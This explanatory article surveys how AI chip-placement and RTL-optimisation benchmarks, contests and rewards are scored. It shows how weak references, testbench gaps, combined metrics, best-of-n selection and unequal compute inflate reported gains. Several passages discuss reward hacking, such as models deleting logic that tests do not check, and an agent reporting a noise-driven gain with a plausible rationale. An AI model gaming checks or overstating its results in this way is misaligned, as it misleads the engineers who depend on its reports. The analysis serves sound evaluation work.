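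A second loop improved the program itself. An automated harness tested each proposed code change on all the circuits and adopted it only if the overall result improved. Venkat credits the researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of "auto-research" but does not say whether an AI model proposed the changes. The harness helped the team choose among starting layouts, including some that spread the smaller macros apart to leave room for wires. In the logged runs on graphics processors, the program evaluated 11,674,931 moves and kept 229,169, or about 2%.

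The team also learned from the search which parts of the formula still mattered. A late version averaged 0.076 for wirelength, 0.519 for density and 1.252 for congestion. After weighting, congestion made up 65% of the total cost, density 27% and wirelength 8%. Reducing congestion by an eighth would have lowered the cost more than eliminating the wirelength term entirely. In one successful version, the team therefore had the program choose moves with a formula that gave congestion five times its official weight, but used the official cost to decide which results to keep.

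Soft macros, which are clusters of cells, became useful at this stage. Moving one can relieve congestion with much less risk than moving a memory block, which can close a wiring channel or cause an overlap. But the benefit may not last beyond the first stage, because a full flow normally places the individual cells again around the macros and may discard the cluster positions that lowered the score.

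The second stage would have tested this, but searches found no second-stage results for Archgen or any other team. Venkat's account has no figures for timing or area after routing. It is therefore unknown whether the proxy leaders also won on the finished layouts.

### Gaming the proxy or doing the task?

There is a good case that Archgen simply did the task. In the first stage, the proxy cost was the specification. Partcl published the formula and the circuits, invited teams to train on them and promised to rank programs by proxy cost. Archgen's program had to produce legal layouts within the time limit, and the rules forbade stored answers. Knowing the formula did not guarantee success. The simulated annealing baseline also searches for a balance of wirelength, density and congestion, but it averaged 2.1251, far behind RePlAce.

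Many of Archgen's improvements should also make sense on a real chip. Leaving room between memory blocks gives the router space for wires, whatever formula the scorer uses. Shrinking the soft macros, by contrast, would change only the score. Moving the soft macros falls between these two cases, because real cells could occupy those positions if the later tools kept them there.

However, the comparison with RePlAce favours a program built around the scorer. RePlAce was designed to minimise wirelength while limiting density, not to minimise this particular congestion estimate, which came to dominate Archgen's cost. Some of the 35% gap therefore reflects the two programs' different objectives.

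Another problem is that the first stage ranked the program on the same 17 circuits that Archgen's harness had used to decide which changes to keep. Some of those changes probably suit these circuits better than other circuits, even though the program contains no stored solutions. A routing contest at the chip-design conference ISPD limited this effect by releasing one layout of each design for testing and keeping another hidden for the final ranking. Partcl used hidden designs only in the second stage.

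Archgen's 0.9507 is not inflated as a measure of proxy cost on the IBM circuits. It would be inflated as evidence of a chip that is 35% better, and no routed result supports even a smaller claim. The title of Venkat's article, which says the team "Ranked First" in the challenge, obscures this distinction because the grand prize depended on the second stage.

Partcl's two stages were a sensible way to limit the time and compute that routing takes, since a team could not win the grand prize on proxy cost alone. But only teams with good enough proxy scores could compete on timing. The seventh-placed team in mid-May had a score of 1.1443, so RePlAce itself would have missed the cut. A program like MaskPlace, which had the longest wires but the best timing of the six in ChiPBench, could have been eliminated before anyone measured its timing.

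## Improvement ratios and the reference designs behind them

A circuit's area, delay and power mean little on their own, since an area of 800 square microns may be excellent for one circuit and wasteful for another. Most benchmarks therefore divide a reference design's value by the submission's. Lower is better for all three measures, so a ratio above 1 means the submission beat the reference. A high ratio can result from a good submission or a poor reference.

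Suppose a reference design takes up 1,000 units of area and an agent's version takes up 800. The improvement ratio is 1,000/800, or 1.25. Somebody then synthesises the same reference code with better settings and gets 820. The agent's ratio falls to 820/800, or 1.025, although its circuit hasn't changed.

A fair comparison would run the agent's code through the tool with the better settings too. If its area then fell to 656, the ratio would be 1.25 again, and the agent would have found a saving that the tool could not. If its area stayed at 800, the agent would mostly have done by hand what the tool does automatically.

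### Waste that a synthesis tool can remove

*CktEvo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models improve whole repositories of RTL, includes a test of this kind. The main experiment used open-source tools. When the researchers repeated it with Design Compiler, a commercial synthesis tool, at its highest effort settings, the gains shrank. Many of the model's edits were reasonable, but Design Compiler often turned the original and the edited code into the same network of gates, so the true ratio for those designs is exactly 1. Some improvement remained, and *CktEvo* argues that it is valuable because industrial margins are tight and the code only has to be rewritten once.

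Conventional algorithms can also find waste that a weak tool leaves behind. *SmaRTLy* (2025) presents one that looks for redundant logic in RTL without using a language model. On ten public circuits, it cut logic area by a further 8.95% compared with Yosys, the usual open-source synthesis tool. On an industrial benchmark with designs averaging millions of gates, it removed 47.2% more area than Yosys. If an agent made the same savings, a benchmark that uses Yosys would credit the agent with all of them.

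The gap between synthesis tools can be larger than the gains that many agents report. *ForgeEDA* (2025), a dataset of circuits, compared Yosys with Design Compiler on 20 designs. On the 16 that Yosys could process, its circuits averaged 1.77 times the area and 1.20 times the delay of Design Compiler's. A team that used Yosys for the reference and Design Compiler for the submission could therefore report an area ratio of about 1.77 without changing the code. Using one tool for both prevents this, but a weak tool still leaves waste in the reference that the agent can remove.

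Published references can leave room for improvement even after someone has tried to optimise them. *RTLScout* (2026) combines an agent that rewrites RTL with a high-effort search over synthesis settings. On a set of test cases from an earlier rewriting system, RTLRewriter, it used 25.8% fewer cells on average than the published reference. An agent that beat the same reference by 10% would still be well short of what is possible. *RTLScout* found that rewriting and synthesis each contribute, so the agent's code can't be credited with the whole 25.8%. Its result on a 16-bit floating-point multiplier is more convincing because the reference it beat was made with a commercial tool.

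### Rewards for circuits that no longer work

The easiest way to shrink a circuit is to remove something it needs. Leaving the cap out of the 8-bit adder saves eight OR gates and shortens the slowest path, but the adder then wraps around on overflow. A scoring rule must give no credit for such a saving.

*ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this in stages. It trains language models to write Verilog by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and gradually learns to earn more. The code must compile, then pass a testbench, then synthesise before the model earns anything for PPA. The PPA reward uses three separate ratios, which divide the reference's power, delay and area by those of the model's design. A design that fails at any stage gets 0 for all later stages.

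Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, train a model afresh on each circuit that it has to improve. They add up the stages with very unequal weights:

reward = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (M_ref / M)

M is the design's PPA product (area × delay × power), and M_ref is the same product for the reference design. The function term is 1 if the design passes its testbench and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what this sum would be with and without a rule that stops the evaluation at the first failure.

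| Design | Reward if every term always counts | Reward if evaluation stops at a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, same PPA product as the reference | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Correct, half the PPA product | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Wrong, half the PPA product | 20.1 | 0.1 |

Alpha-RTL stops at the first failure, so the wrong design earns 0.1 and never reaches synthesis. Without that rule, it would earn almost twice as much as a correct design that matches the reference. Correctness would be worth one point, the same as a 9% reduction in the reference's PPA product, and removing the adder's cap might well save that much. Anyone who reused the reward weights without the rule would be training a model to break circuits.

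### What a passed testbench proves

Both systems check function with a testbench. This is riskier in optimisation than in ordinary code writing, because an optimiser gains by removing whatever the tests don't exercise.

Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) come close to asking for this in *PRISM*. Their system counts a rewritten circuit as equivalent to the original if the two produce matching outputs on one testbench. They instruct the language model to narrow internal signals when this is "provably safe under TB behavior", where TB is the testbench. They also tell it to delete unused signals and unreachable branches while preserving the testbench's outputs.

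The earlier testbench used only inputs below 128, so it never set the adder's carry. A model following these instructions could delete the carry and the eight OR gates, and every output the testbench checks would still match. Area, delay and power would all fall. The PPA figures would be accurate, but they would describe a different circuit from the one specified.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the testbenches for ChipSeek's training and kept only the pairs in which the code was functionally correct. This filter removes testbenches that reject correct code, but it would keep one that accepts almost anything unless the testbenches were also run on faulty code.

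Alpha-RTL uses the testbenches from RTLLM. Li, Mandell and Pan found that 44.2% of model-written designs that pass those tests fail formal verification, which is a reason for caution about Alpha-RTL's results. Their figure comes from ordinary generated designs, so it doesn't measure how many of Alpha-RTL's winners are wrong. However, Alpha-RTL makes 16 attempts in each of 100 rounds, or 1,600 per circuit, and selects for small size and speed, which gives it many chances to find a gap in the tests.

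An equivalence check would close most of these gaps, and optimisation benchmarks can always use the starting design as the trusted circuit for comparison. For the adder without its cap, the check would fail and return a counterexample, such as the inputs 200 and 100.

Many good optimisations change when the outputs appear. For example, an engineer can speed up a slow adder by pipelining it, which means splitting the work across clock ticks. The circuit adds the lower four bits on one tick and the upper four on the next. The carry travels a shorter distance within each tick, so the clock can run faster, but every answer comes one tick later. An equivalence check that compares outputs tick by tick would reject this adder. The engineer can set the checker to allow for a one-tick delay, but a fixed setting doesn't work if the delay varies, as it does in a decoder that waits for memory.

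AIChipBench handles this by comparing results only when the circuit completes a data transfer. Wang and colleagues don't fix the number of clock ticks, so that agents can pipeline or reorder the work, but this means they again rely mostly on sampled tests to check correctness. In the ChipArc project, Wang and colleagues added a formal step to simulation when they extended their system from bug fixing to PPA. This step proves that a design follows the rules for exchanging data, even in cases that sampled tests could miss, but only for a limited number of clock ticks. The system then accepts a change only if the design tools report an improvement.

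### One number for three measures

A correct design can still get a misleading score if the formula combines power, delay and area into one number. A design with half the reference's area, half its power and twice its delay has a PPA product of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 times the reference's, so it scores twice as good under Alpha-RTL's formula, although it runs at half the speed. Chen and colleagues compare models by the product of energy, delay and area, which counts delay twice because energy is power multiplied by time. By this measure, the same design scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, which is no improvement over the reference.

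Real adders show the same effect. The small and medium 64-bit adders from CircuitVAE have almost equal area-delay products, 209 and 206. But the medium one has 27% more area and 23% less delay, so most engineers would prefer one over the other.

Adding percentages has a similar weakness. Abdollahi and colleagues sum the relative reductions in area, power and delay, so a design with 30% less area, 10% less power and 20% more delay gets +0.2. They use the sum only to train a model that predicts which candidates are worth a full synthesis run. The system keeps a Pareto front of designs that an engineer can choose from.

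The choice usually depends on the clock target. If the circuit has 0.5 nanoseconds for an addition, CircuitVAE's small adder is fast enough and the medium one wastes area. At 0.4 nanoseconds, the small adder is too slow, so its low area is irrelevant. The product of area and delay doesn't account for the target, and it keeps improving with speed even after the target has been met. It can therefore make a sensible reference look poor if its designer stopped once the circuit was fast enough and saved area instead.

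*Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (2026), which uses language-model agents to tune chip designs, follows the more usual engineering practice. Its agents first try to bring the worst slack to zero or above, and only then minimise the sum of area and power, each divided by its starting value. Under this rule, the half-speed design's low area would count only if the design still met the clock constraint.

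*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi et al., 2026) scores a whole set of designs instead. It treats each design's power, delay and area ratios as coordinates and computes the hypervolume, which is the volume of all the points that at least one design equals or beats. For a single design, the hypervolume is the product of its three ratios, so it has the same weakness as the PPA product. The two measures differ only when the set contains several designs.

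With area and delay alone, a design with half the area and twice the delay has ratios of 2 and 0.5 and covers 2 × 0.5 = 1. A design with the opposite trade-off also covers 1. The two overlap in a square of 0.5 × 0.5, so together they cover 1.75. A second copy of the first design would add nothing. A model trained on this reward scored 13.3 percentage points higher on relative hypervolume than one with no PPA training, and 14.4 points higher than one trained on a single combined score. If the two figures are directly comparable, the model trained on a combined score was slightly worse at producing a useful range of designs than the one with no PPA training.

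### A 65% reduction

Alpha-RTL's headline result also depends on how Zhou and colleagues average across circuits. On the 44 RTLLM designs that all four compared methods completed, the ratio of its PPA product to the reference's had a geometric mean of 0.349, a 65.1% reduction. The ordinary mean of the same ratios was 0.527, a 47.3% reduction. Geometric means are a standard way to average ratios, but a few extreme values can change them a lot. If nine designs match the reference and a tenth has a ratio of 0.001, the geometric mean is about 0.5.

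Six of the 44 designs didn't improve on the reference, so some of the others must have improved by a very large amount. The references and tests for the designs with the largest gains most need checking. Zhou and colleagues also note that the timing tool reports a delay of zero for a few designs, so the PPA product compares only area for those designs.

Alpha-RTL provides better evidence that the gains don't all come from weak teaching examples. It reduced the area-delay product of part of the floating-point unit in the XuanTie C910, an industrial processor, by 59.4%. The original is production code, but its engineers presumably wrote it for a commercial tool and a particular clock target, while this experiment used Yosys and rewarded any reduction in the area-delay product. Given CktEvo's result, it would be worth synthesising both versions with a commercial tool to see how much of the 59.4%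 remains.

### AIChipBench's speed-and-area track

AIChipBench's four agents built decoders, and each also made 384 attempts to improve a correct one. An improved design must stay correct, run at least 5% faster and use at most 2% more logic. The benchmark checks speed and logic separately instead of multiplying them into one score. It measures speed in tokens per second and logic in look-up tables (LUTs), which are small blocks in an FPGA, a chip that users can configure after manufacture. The smallest of the four starting designs produces 3.999 tokens per second with about 61,800 LUTs, so an improved version must produce at least 4.199 tokens per second and may use up to about 63,000 LUTs.

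| Agent | Still correct | Improved | Median speed gain when improved | Agent-hours per improved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 294 | 184 | 14.5% | 24.9 |
| Sol 5.6 | 260 | 151 | 17.0% | 31.6 |
| Astra 6 | 199 | 123 | 12.9% | 39.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 212 | 111 | 12.2% | 43.0 |
| All four | 965 | 569 | | |

Of the 1,536 attempts, 965 ended with a correct design. Of those, 569 were improved and the other 396 missed a threshold. The remaining 571 attempts ended without a correct design, even though every agent started with one. The speed gains in the table leave out the 396 and the 571, so they overstate what a typical attempt achieves.

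These counts use figures from before place and route, calculated as if every design reached the target clock of 126 MHz. Speed is the clock frequency divided by the number of clock cycles per token. Suppose an agent cuts the cycles by 10%, which should raise speed by 11%. If the longer wires on the finished layout limit the clock to 118 MHz, the gain is only 4% and the design fails the rule.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by placing and routing every correct design three times, each time from a different random starting point. Of the 569 improved designs, 495 still met the rule and 74 did not. Another 33 designs that had originally missed it now met it, bringing the total to 528. The earlier estimate was only about 8% too high overall, but it was wrong about 107 designs.

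The errors were also large enough to change close rankings. The benchmark's overall score multiplies an agent's success rates on the two tracks. Before routing, Fable led Sol by 25.0 to 24.5, and Astra led Opus by 16.8 to 16.5. After routing, Sol led Fable by 23.7 to 22.8, and Opus led Astra by 15.6 to 14.9. Fable and Sol stayed well ahead of Astra and Opus.

The gains also depend on how much room for improvement the starting designs left. Wang and colleagues had reorganised buffers and scheduling in their own versions of two of them, which raised speed by about 12%. The agents' median gains of 12% to 17% are therefore roughly what one would expect from reference designs that nobody had fully tuned. The improvements are real, but they don't show that the agents could improve a decoder that a team of engineers had already spent months on.

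The area rule also counts only LUTs. An FPGA has separate memory blocks and multipliers, so an agent could move work into those without using up its 2% allowance. The energy results make this somewhat less of a concern, since the median improved design from each agent produced 10.0% to 13.4% more tokens per unit of energy. Wang and colleagues also ran eight agent designs and three references on a real board, where power was within 3.5% of the estimates. These results are all for FPGAs and can't be compared with figures for custom chips.

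### Tasks with a known target

A benchmark can also set a target that its makers know is achievable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, for the PPA tasks of POSTEDA-BENCH, which cover the last adjustments to a design after the tools have run. They took public designs with more than 300 cells, which excludes most textbook exercises, and ran each through OpenROAD with many combinations of settings. For a single-measure task, the target was the best power, speed or area that any of these runs achieved. They then worsened one or more settings and, without telling the agent what they had changed, asked it to get back to the target.

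An improvement ratio would mean little here, because the researchers chose how bad the starting point was. To succeed, a design must reach the target and pass a testbench-based check against the original. A few of the speed tasks need changes to the RTL itself, such as pipelining.

The best success rate on single-measure tasks was 64.56%, but those tasks place no limits on the other two measures, so an agent may reach a power target by making the circuit larger or slower. The best success rate was 20.00% on multi-measure tasks, where the targets lie on the Pareto front. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do better, but the difference between the two kinds of task is still informative.

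POSTEDA-BENCH also gives partial credit, with a penalty for damage. For each measure that misses its target, the score is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes. In one task the shortest workable clock period is 212.2 picoseconds and the target is 210.0, so reaching 211.1 earns 0.5. A measure that already meets its limit earns 1 if it stays within the limit. If it goes over, the score is

1 − (final − initial) / (limit − initial)

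Suppose power starts at 90 units with a limit of 100. An agent meets the speed target but raises power to 120. It earns 1 for speed and 1 − 30/10 = −2 for power, for an average of −0.5. If the score multiplied the measures instead of averaging them, the same change could have counted as progress, given a large enough speed gain. Several models had negative averages on the multi-measure tasks, including −39% for Qwen3.5-27B, because they optimized one measure and made the others worse.

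### IC-Atlas: from specification to layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) starts at an earlier stage of design, with a specification. The November 2026 benchmark has 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, and agents must produce a physical layout for each. Separate evaluators then test whether the layout functions correctly and obeys the physical rules. They also analyse the post-layout timing and power of digital circuits, and simulate analog circuits with the unwanted electrical effects of their wiring included.

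In 396 runs of six agents, 25.0% of the final digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. If every agent ran each task twice, as the total suggests, these percentages correspond to 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs.

IC-Atlas measures the quality of a delivered design relative to a baseline, and Wong reports substantial gains in successful runs. To interpret those gains, a reader needs to know what share of runs qualified. If a quarter of runs qualified with an average gain of 40%, and an engineer kept the baseline whenever a run failed, the average gain across all runs would be 10%.

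A second score, Optimization Trajectory Quality, covers the whole run. It averages the best verified quality so far over the computing work the agent has used, then lowers the result according to the share of saved versions that failed the checks. Suppose an agent's best valid design has a quality of 1.0 for the first half of its work and 1.4 for the second half, for an average of 1.2. If 60% of its saved versions were valid and the discount is a simple multiplication, the score is 0.72. Another agent that also started at 1.0 but reached 1.4 after a tenth of the work, with every saved version valid, would score 1.36, although the two final designs are equally good.

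The discount penalises a common weakness. Wong found that agents had trouble keeping working designs and earlier gains, and repairing faults they had already diagnosed. In AIChipBench, 571 attempts started with a correct decoder and finished without one, which fits the same pattern. Some of those agents could have done better by submitting the decoder they were given, which would at least have counted as correct.

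## Results that cannot be compared across papers and runs

Two teams can honestly test the same program on the same circuit and still publish numbers that differ by a factor of two. They may have set up the circuit differently, run the program a different number of times, or had different luck. Placement research has had this problem for more than 25 years, since long before AI agents were used for placement.

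### The "standard method" of 2001

When Patrick Madden of Binghamton University began working on placement, he collected results from recent papers in a spreadsheet to see what he would have to beat. The results could not be meaningfully compared, as Rana, Bacchav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarker*, a talk Madden gave at the ISPD conference. Only some teams left channels for wiring between the rows of cells. Teams also used different numbers of rows and often moved the pads, which connect the chip to the outside.

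Any of these choices changes the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), however well the program places the cells. Suppose a net connects a pad at (0, 0) to a cell at (10, 30). Its HPWL is 40. Sliding the pad up the edge to (0, 30) reduces the HPWL to 10, although the cell hasn't moved. Differences between the three file formats in use could also change a reported result by a factor of four. Madden emailed a dozen groups to ask how they computed their results. Although there was no standard method, they all replied, in one form or another, that they used it.

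Madden published a survey of the problem in 2001. The journal version, *Reporting of standard cell placement results* (2002), warns that differences in reporting can draw researchers towards ideas with little promise and away from better ones.

ISPD held its first placement contest in 2005, with nine academic programs and eight new circuits taken from industrial designs. For the second contest, teams submitted their programs and the organisers ran them on circuits the teams had not seen (Nam, Alpert and Villarrubia, 2006, *The ISPD 2006 Placement Contest and Benchmark Suite*). So every program started from the same rows and pads, and the same people measured the results. The 2005 placements are still online, so anyone can recompute their wirelength and check them for overlaps.

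The organisers also changed the rules when they saw problems. The 2005 contest scored only wirelength, and the 2006 contest added crowding and runtime. In 2014, some teams filled parts of the chip completely to shorten the wires, so the 2015 contest set a density limit, as Bustany, Chinnery and colleagues describe in *ISPD 2014 & 2015 Detailed Routing-Driven Placement Contests*. By then the organisers were routing each layout in detail before scoring it.

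But a contest ranks only the programs that enter it, and later papers can measure the same circuits in their own way. Kahng (2021), in *Advancing Placement*, still listed a better understanding of "Who's on top?" as the field's first challenge.

### Two results for ChiPFormer

ChiPFormer is a small neural network that places macros one at a time. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *ChiPFormer* and tested it on the IBM circuits that Partcl later used for its contest. *Chip Placement with Diffusion Models* (Lee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested it again for comparison with the paper's own program, which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The table gives HPWL for ibm01, one of the smallest of these circuits.

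| Program | Lai and colleagues, as printed (× 10^7) | The same, corrected (millions) | Lee and colleagues (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChiPFormer | 16.70 | 1.67 | 3.35 |
| MaskPlace | 24.18 | 2.42 | 3.33 |
| RePlAce | 22.82 | 2.28 | not tested |
| DREAMPlace | not tested | not tested | 2.23 |

The correction is needed because the table in the 2023 paper has the wrong power of ten. According to Rana and colleagues, the exponent should be 5, and the ChiPFormer team has confirmed the typo. Other results support this. With an exponent of 5, RePlAce gets 2.28 million, close to the confirmed result of about 2.15 million that Rana and colleagues give. With an exponent of 7, ChiPFormer would need nearly 12,000 units of wire per net on ibm01, compared with about 290 on adaptec1, a much larger circuit in the same paper. The two suites may use different units of length, but the units probably don't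 differ enough to explain that gap. Anyone who compared a new program's result of 2 million with the printed table would seem to have cut wirelength by a factor of more than 80.

On ibm01, the corrected figure is still only half of the one that Lee and colleagues report. ChiPFormer uses 22% less wire than RePlAce's 2.15 million by the corrected figure, but 56% more by Lee and colleagues' figure. Their figure for ChiPFormer is higher on all 17 circuits that the two papers share, by between 11% and 101%, with a median of 54%.

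Lee and colleagues point to one likely cause. Lai and colleagues used ChiPFormer's layout as a starting point, then let DREAMPlace move the macros again along with the cells. Lee and colleagues kept the macros where ChiPFormer had put them, because otherwise it is unclear how much ChiPFormer contributed to the result. Both experiments are reasonable, but the first measures a complete flow, which is what an engineer would use, and the second measures the macro positions, so putting their results in one table is misleading. Lai and colleagues did this for another set of circuits, where they copied their rivals' results from earlier papers, although they note that some of those methods kept the macros fixed.

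This probably isn't the whole explanation, because MaskPlace also did worse in the later paper on all 17 circuits, by 6% to 54%. The two teams may have defined macros differently. Lai and colleagues say the IBM files don't distinguish macros from cells, so they chose 256 blocks in each circuit to treat as macros. Partcl's counts for the same suite reach more than twice that number.

Nobody outside the two teams can settle the question, because ChiPFormer's placements are not available. A short script could recompute the wirelength from the coordinates and check whether any blocks overlap or any pads have moved.

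Rana and colleagues think the problem is widespread. They list errors in AI papers' layouts and results: overlapping blocks, moved or removed pads, and wirelengths that count only the macros or only some of them. They say reviewers missed these errors and many researchers don't answer emails about them. Their remedy is Benchmarker, an open-source website where people can track papers, flag errors and share results. Users can also add benchmarks and measures for tasks other than placement. How much the site helps will depend on whether people share their placements as well as their numbers. Partcl's judges showed how much this can matter when they reran self-reported contest scores.

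### Noise from one run to the next

Results can differ even when two teams agree on every detail of the procedure. A placement tool makes a long series of decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. A new random seed, a renamed cell or a different order of lines in the input file can change an early decision and so lead to a different layout. In the 2006 contest, one program produced a layout for the circuit newblue2 that had a few overlaps when the organisers ran the program on an AMD machine, and none when they ran it on an Intel machine.

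Lai and colleagues report a standard deviation for each of ChiPFormer's results on eight circuits from the 2005 contest, ranging from 0.2% of the wirelength on bigblue1 to 6.2% on bigblue4. Some of the claimed improvements are not much larger than the standard deviation for the same circuit. On adaptec1, ChiPFormer beat the best earlier result by 0.3%, which is about one standard deviation. On adaptec3, the improvement was 7.4% and the standard deviation 5.7%. The table gives no standard deviations for the earlier results, so a reader can't tell whether they came from lucky or unlucky runs. But on bigblue3, the improvement was 10.1% and the standard deviation 1.1%, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

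Noise also causes problems in ordinary engineering. Adya, Markov and Villarrubia note that design flows that alternate between changing the logic and placing it again need placements that stay stable from run to run. Otherwise, an engineer can't tell whether the last change helped.

### The best of many runs

Noise becomes a bias when a team reports only its best run. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n runs beats the average by σ × E_n, where

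E_n = n × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. Here φ is the height of the curve at z and Φ is the share of draws that fall below z. For 20 runs, E_n is 1.87. If σ is 2%, the best of 20 therefore looks about 3.7% better than average.

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average, σ = 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 3.7% |
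| 100 | 5.0% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% |

The value of this lead depends on what the team selected. If it ran a placement program 20 times and kept the best layout, that layout has 3.7% less wire than average, and an engineer can use it. But the program is no better than before, and a rival also given 20 runs would gain just as much.

Suppose an agent tries 20 edits to a circuit's code, none of which makes a real difference. If it runs the design tools after each edit and keeps the one with the best result, it will report a gain of about 3.7% and may offer a plausible reason for it. Rerunning the original and edited code with several new seeds would, on average, show no gain.

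Reporting the best run also favours programs with erratic results. Wizwand's *Macro Placement on adaptec1 (HPWL Statistics)* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives an average HPWL (lower is better) of 69.1 for the program MacroDiff+ and 71.0 for WireMask-BBO. But WireMask-BBO's results vary about twice as much, with a standard deviation of 2.1 compared with 1.0, and its best run is slightly better, at 68.0 compared with 68.1. If both programs' results follow bell curves, WireMask-BBO should usually have the better best run once each program has run about 15 times or more. DREAMPlace is ahead of both, at 64.7.

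### Unequal effort

Competing systems rarely get the same number of attempts. Lai and colleagues, in their tests of macro placement alone, allowed MaskPlace 3,000 attempts per circuit, an older system 50,000, and ChiPFormer one, 300 or 2,000. On adaptec1, ChiPFormer's wirelength was 16% worse than MaskPlace's after one attempt, 8% better after 300 and 13% better after 2,000. They disclose these numbers, and ChiPFormer had the fewest attempts.

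However, the count leaves out earlier training. Before its first attempt on a new circuit, ChiPFormer had trained on 4,500 layouts that MaskPlace had produced for nine other circuits. Someone with hundreds of circuits to place can ignore this work because it is spread over all of them, but someone with only one circuit can't.

Equal attempts don't guarantee a fair test either. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) gave ChiPFormer and its own system, MaskRegulate, the same number of practice rounds on each circuit, and MaskRegulate's wirelength was 19% to 29% lower on three circuits. But the paper leaves a comparison with both systems pre-trained on the same chips to future work, which suggests that MaskRegulate had more relevant pre-training in this test.

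Systems that call a commercial language model add further costs. Each VeoPlace run makes 125 calls to Google's Gemini, and each call returns eight suggestions. Uchendu and colleagues also used three versions of Gemini for different experiments, so the gains in different parts of their paper may come from different models. Token use matters even more for agents that work through text, such as HORIZON, which used 210 million tokens. Computing time is also one of the main points in the dispute over Google's AlphaChip.

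Human effort is the hardest resource to measure. Researchers may spend months tuning their own system and then run its rivals with default settings, as Lai and colleagues did. A rival can also be at a disadvantage because the task doesn't suit it. Lee and colleagues first compared their program with DREAMPlace on simplified circuits, with the cells grouped into 512 clusters, and their program used 20% less wire. They point out that DREAMPlace is not designed for clustered circuits. When both programs produced layouts with all the individual cells, the lead fell to 4%.

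A single circuit, ibm10, accounts for 97% of the 4% difference between the two averages, and DREAMPlace had less wire on eight of the 18 circuits. On ibm10, Lee and colleagues report a wire length of 44.8 million for DREAMPlace and 30.2 million for their own program. Lai and colleagues' corrected figure for RePlAce, a program of the same type as DREAMPlace, is 27.4 million, so DREAMPlace may have had a bad result on that circuit. Without ibm10, the two programs are level. Lee and colleagues' program still has a practical advantage over the other learning systems they tested, because it takes minutes per circuit instead of hours.

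### Putting a price on attempts

One response to unequal effort is to charge for it. The FPL 2026 conference hosted a contest for agents that speed up finished designs for FPGAs, the configurable chips that AIChipBench also uses. Xilinx's *Scoring Criteria* gives the score for each circuit as

score = α − (0.1 × α)β − (0.1 × α)γ

where α is the gain in clock speed in megahertz, β is the amount spent on language models in dollars, and γ is the running time in hours. Each dollar and each hour therefore costs 10% of the gain. An agent that adds 50 MHz, spends $2 and takes half an hour scores 50 − 10 − 2.5 = 37.5.

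Negative scores count as zero, and designs that fail to route or that behave differently from the original in simulation also score zero. Each circuit has a one-hour limit. The organisers provide the account that pays for the models, with a budget of at least $1 per circuit, and teams can't add their own money. The budget covers the whole evaluation, so an agent could presumably spend $2 on one circuit by spending less on others.

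The rule discourages long searches. If the agent in the example spent a third dollar in the same half hour, it would keep 65% of its gain instead of 75%, so it would need a gain of 57.7 MHz to maintain its score. A rival that added 42 MHz but spent 20 cents and took 15 minutes would score 40.1 and rank higher with a slower circuit. The final result depends on each team's average rank over all the circuits, so a narrow lead on a circuit counts as much as a wide one.

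The 2006 placement contest shows how much adjusting scores for runtime can matter. Lower scores were better, and the organisers added about 4% to a program's score if it took twice the median time and subtracted about 4% if it took half, up to a limit of 10%. They also published the results without this adjustment. In the table, a program with the best result on every circuit would score 1.00.

| Program | Wirelength only | With crowding | With crowding and runtime |
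|---|---|---|---|
| NTUplace | **1.02** | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| mPL6 | 1.03 | **1.02** | 1.04 |
| Kraftwerk | 1.09 | 1.08 | **1.03** |

Different scoring rules produce different winners. Kraftwerk used about 7% more wire than NTUplace but won the contest because it typically needed less than half the median time.

There are good reasons to penalize computation in a contest score. Without a penalty, the team with the most computing power could win by running the same program more often. Engineers also care about speed, since they may run a placement tool many times a day. ISPD has kept runtime in the score of several later contests, including the 2026 one that Kahng, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Placement Buffering and Sizing Contest*.

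For research results, it is better to report cost and quality separately than to combine them in one score, because the right exchange rate between them depends on the user. A company that will make ten million chips would gladly pay thousands of dollars for a circuit that is 2% faster, while a student with one FPGA would not. Language model prices also change quickly. If they halved, the agent in the example would score 42.5 instead of 37.5 with the same circuit, so scores from different years would not be comparable. A reader who has the megahertz, tokens and hours separately can apply today's prices or ignore cost.

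## The dispute over Google's AlphaChip

AlphaChip is Google's system for macro placement. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in June 2021, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it works better than older methods. The dispute involves most of the problems in the previous sections, including a proxy cost, private test designs, disputed baselines and unequal amounts of computing power. It is also unusually well documented. One group of critics ran a large comparison, AlphaChip's creators listed what they thought was wrong with it, and the critics ran it again with most of those things changed.

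### What Google claimed and released

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's macros. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. Another program then positions the standard cells, grouped into several hundred clusters. The system computes a proxy cost from wirelength, density and congestion, and the neural network that placed the macros receives the negative of that cost as its reward. The *Nature* team first trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's TPUs (chips for running AI models), a step they call pre-training. They then trained it further on each block it had to place.

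The paper claimed that this second stage took less than six hours and produced layouts at least comparable to human ones on every key measure. AlphaChip had better worst slack than the human designers on all five TPU blocks. If the two were equally good, AlphaChip would win on all five about 3% of the time. But its total negative slack (TNS) was better on only two blocks, and on one it was 73% worse. RePlAce, the academic program in the comparison, used the least wire on three blocks.

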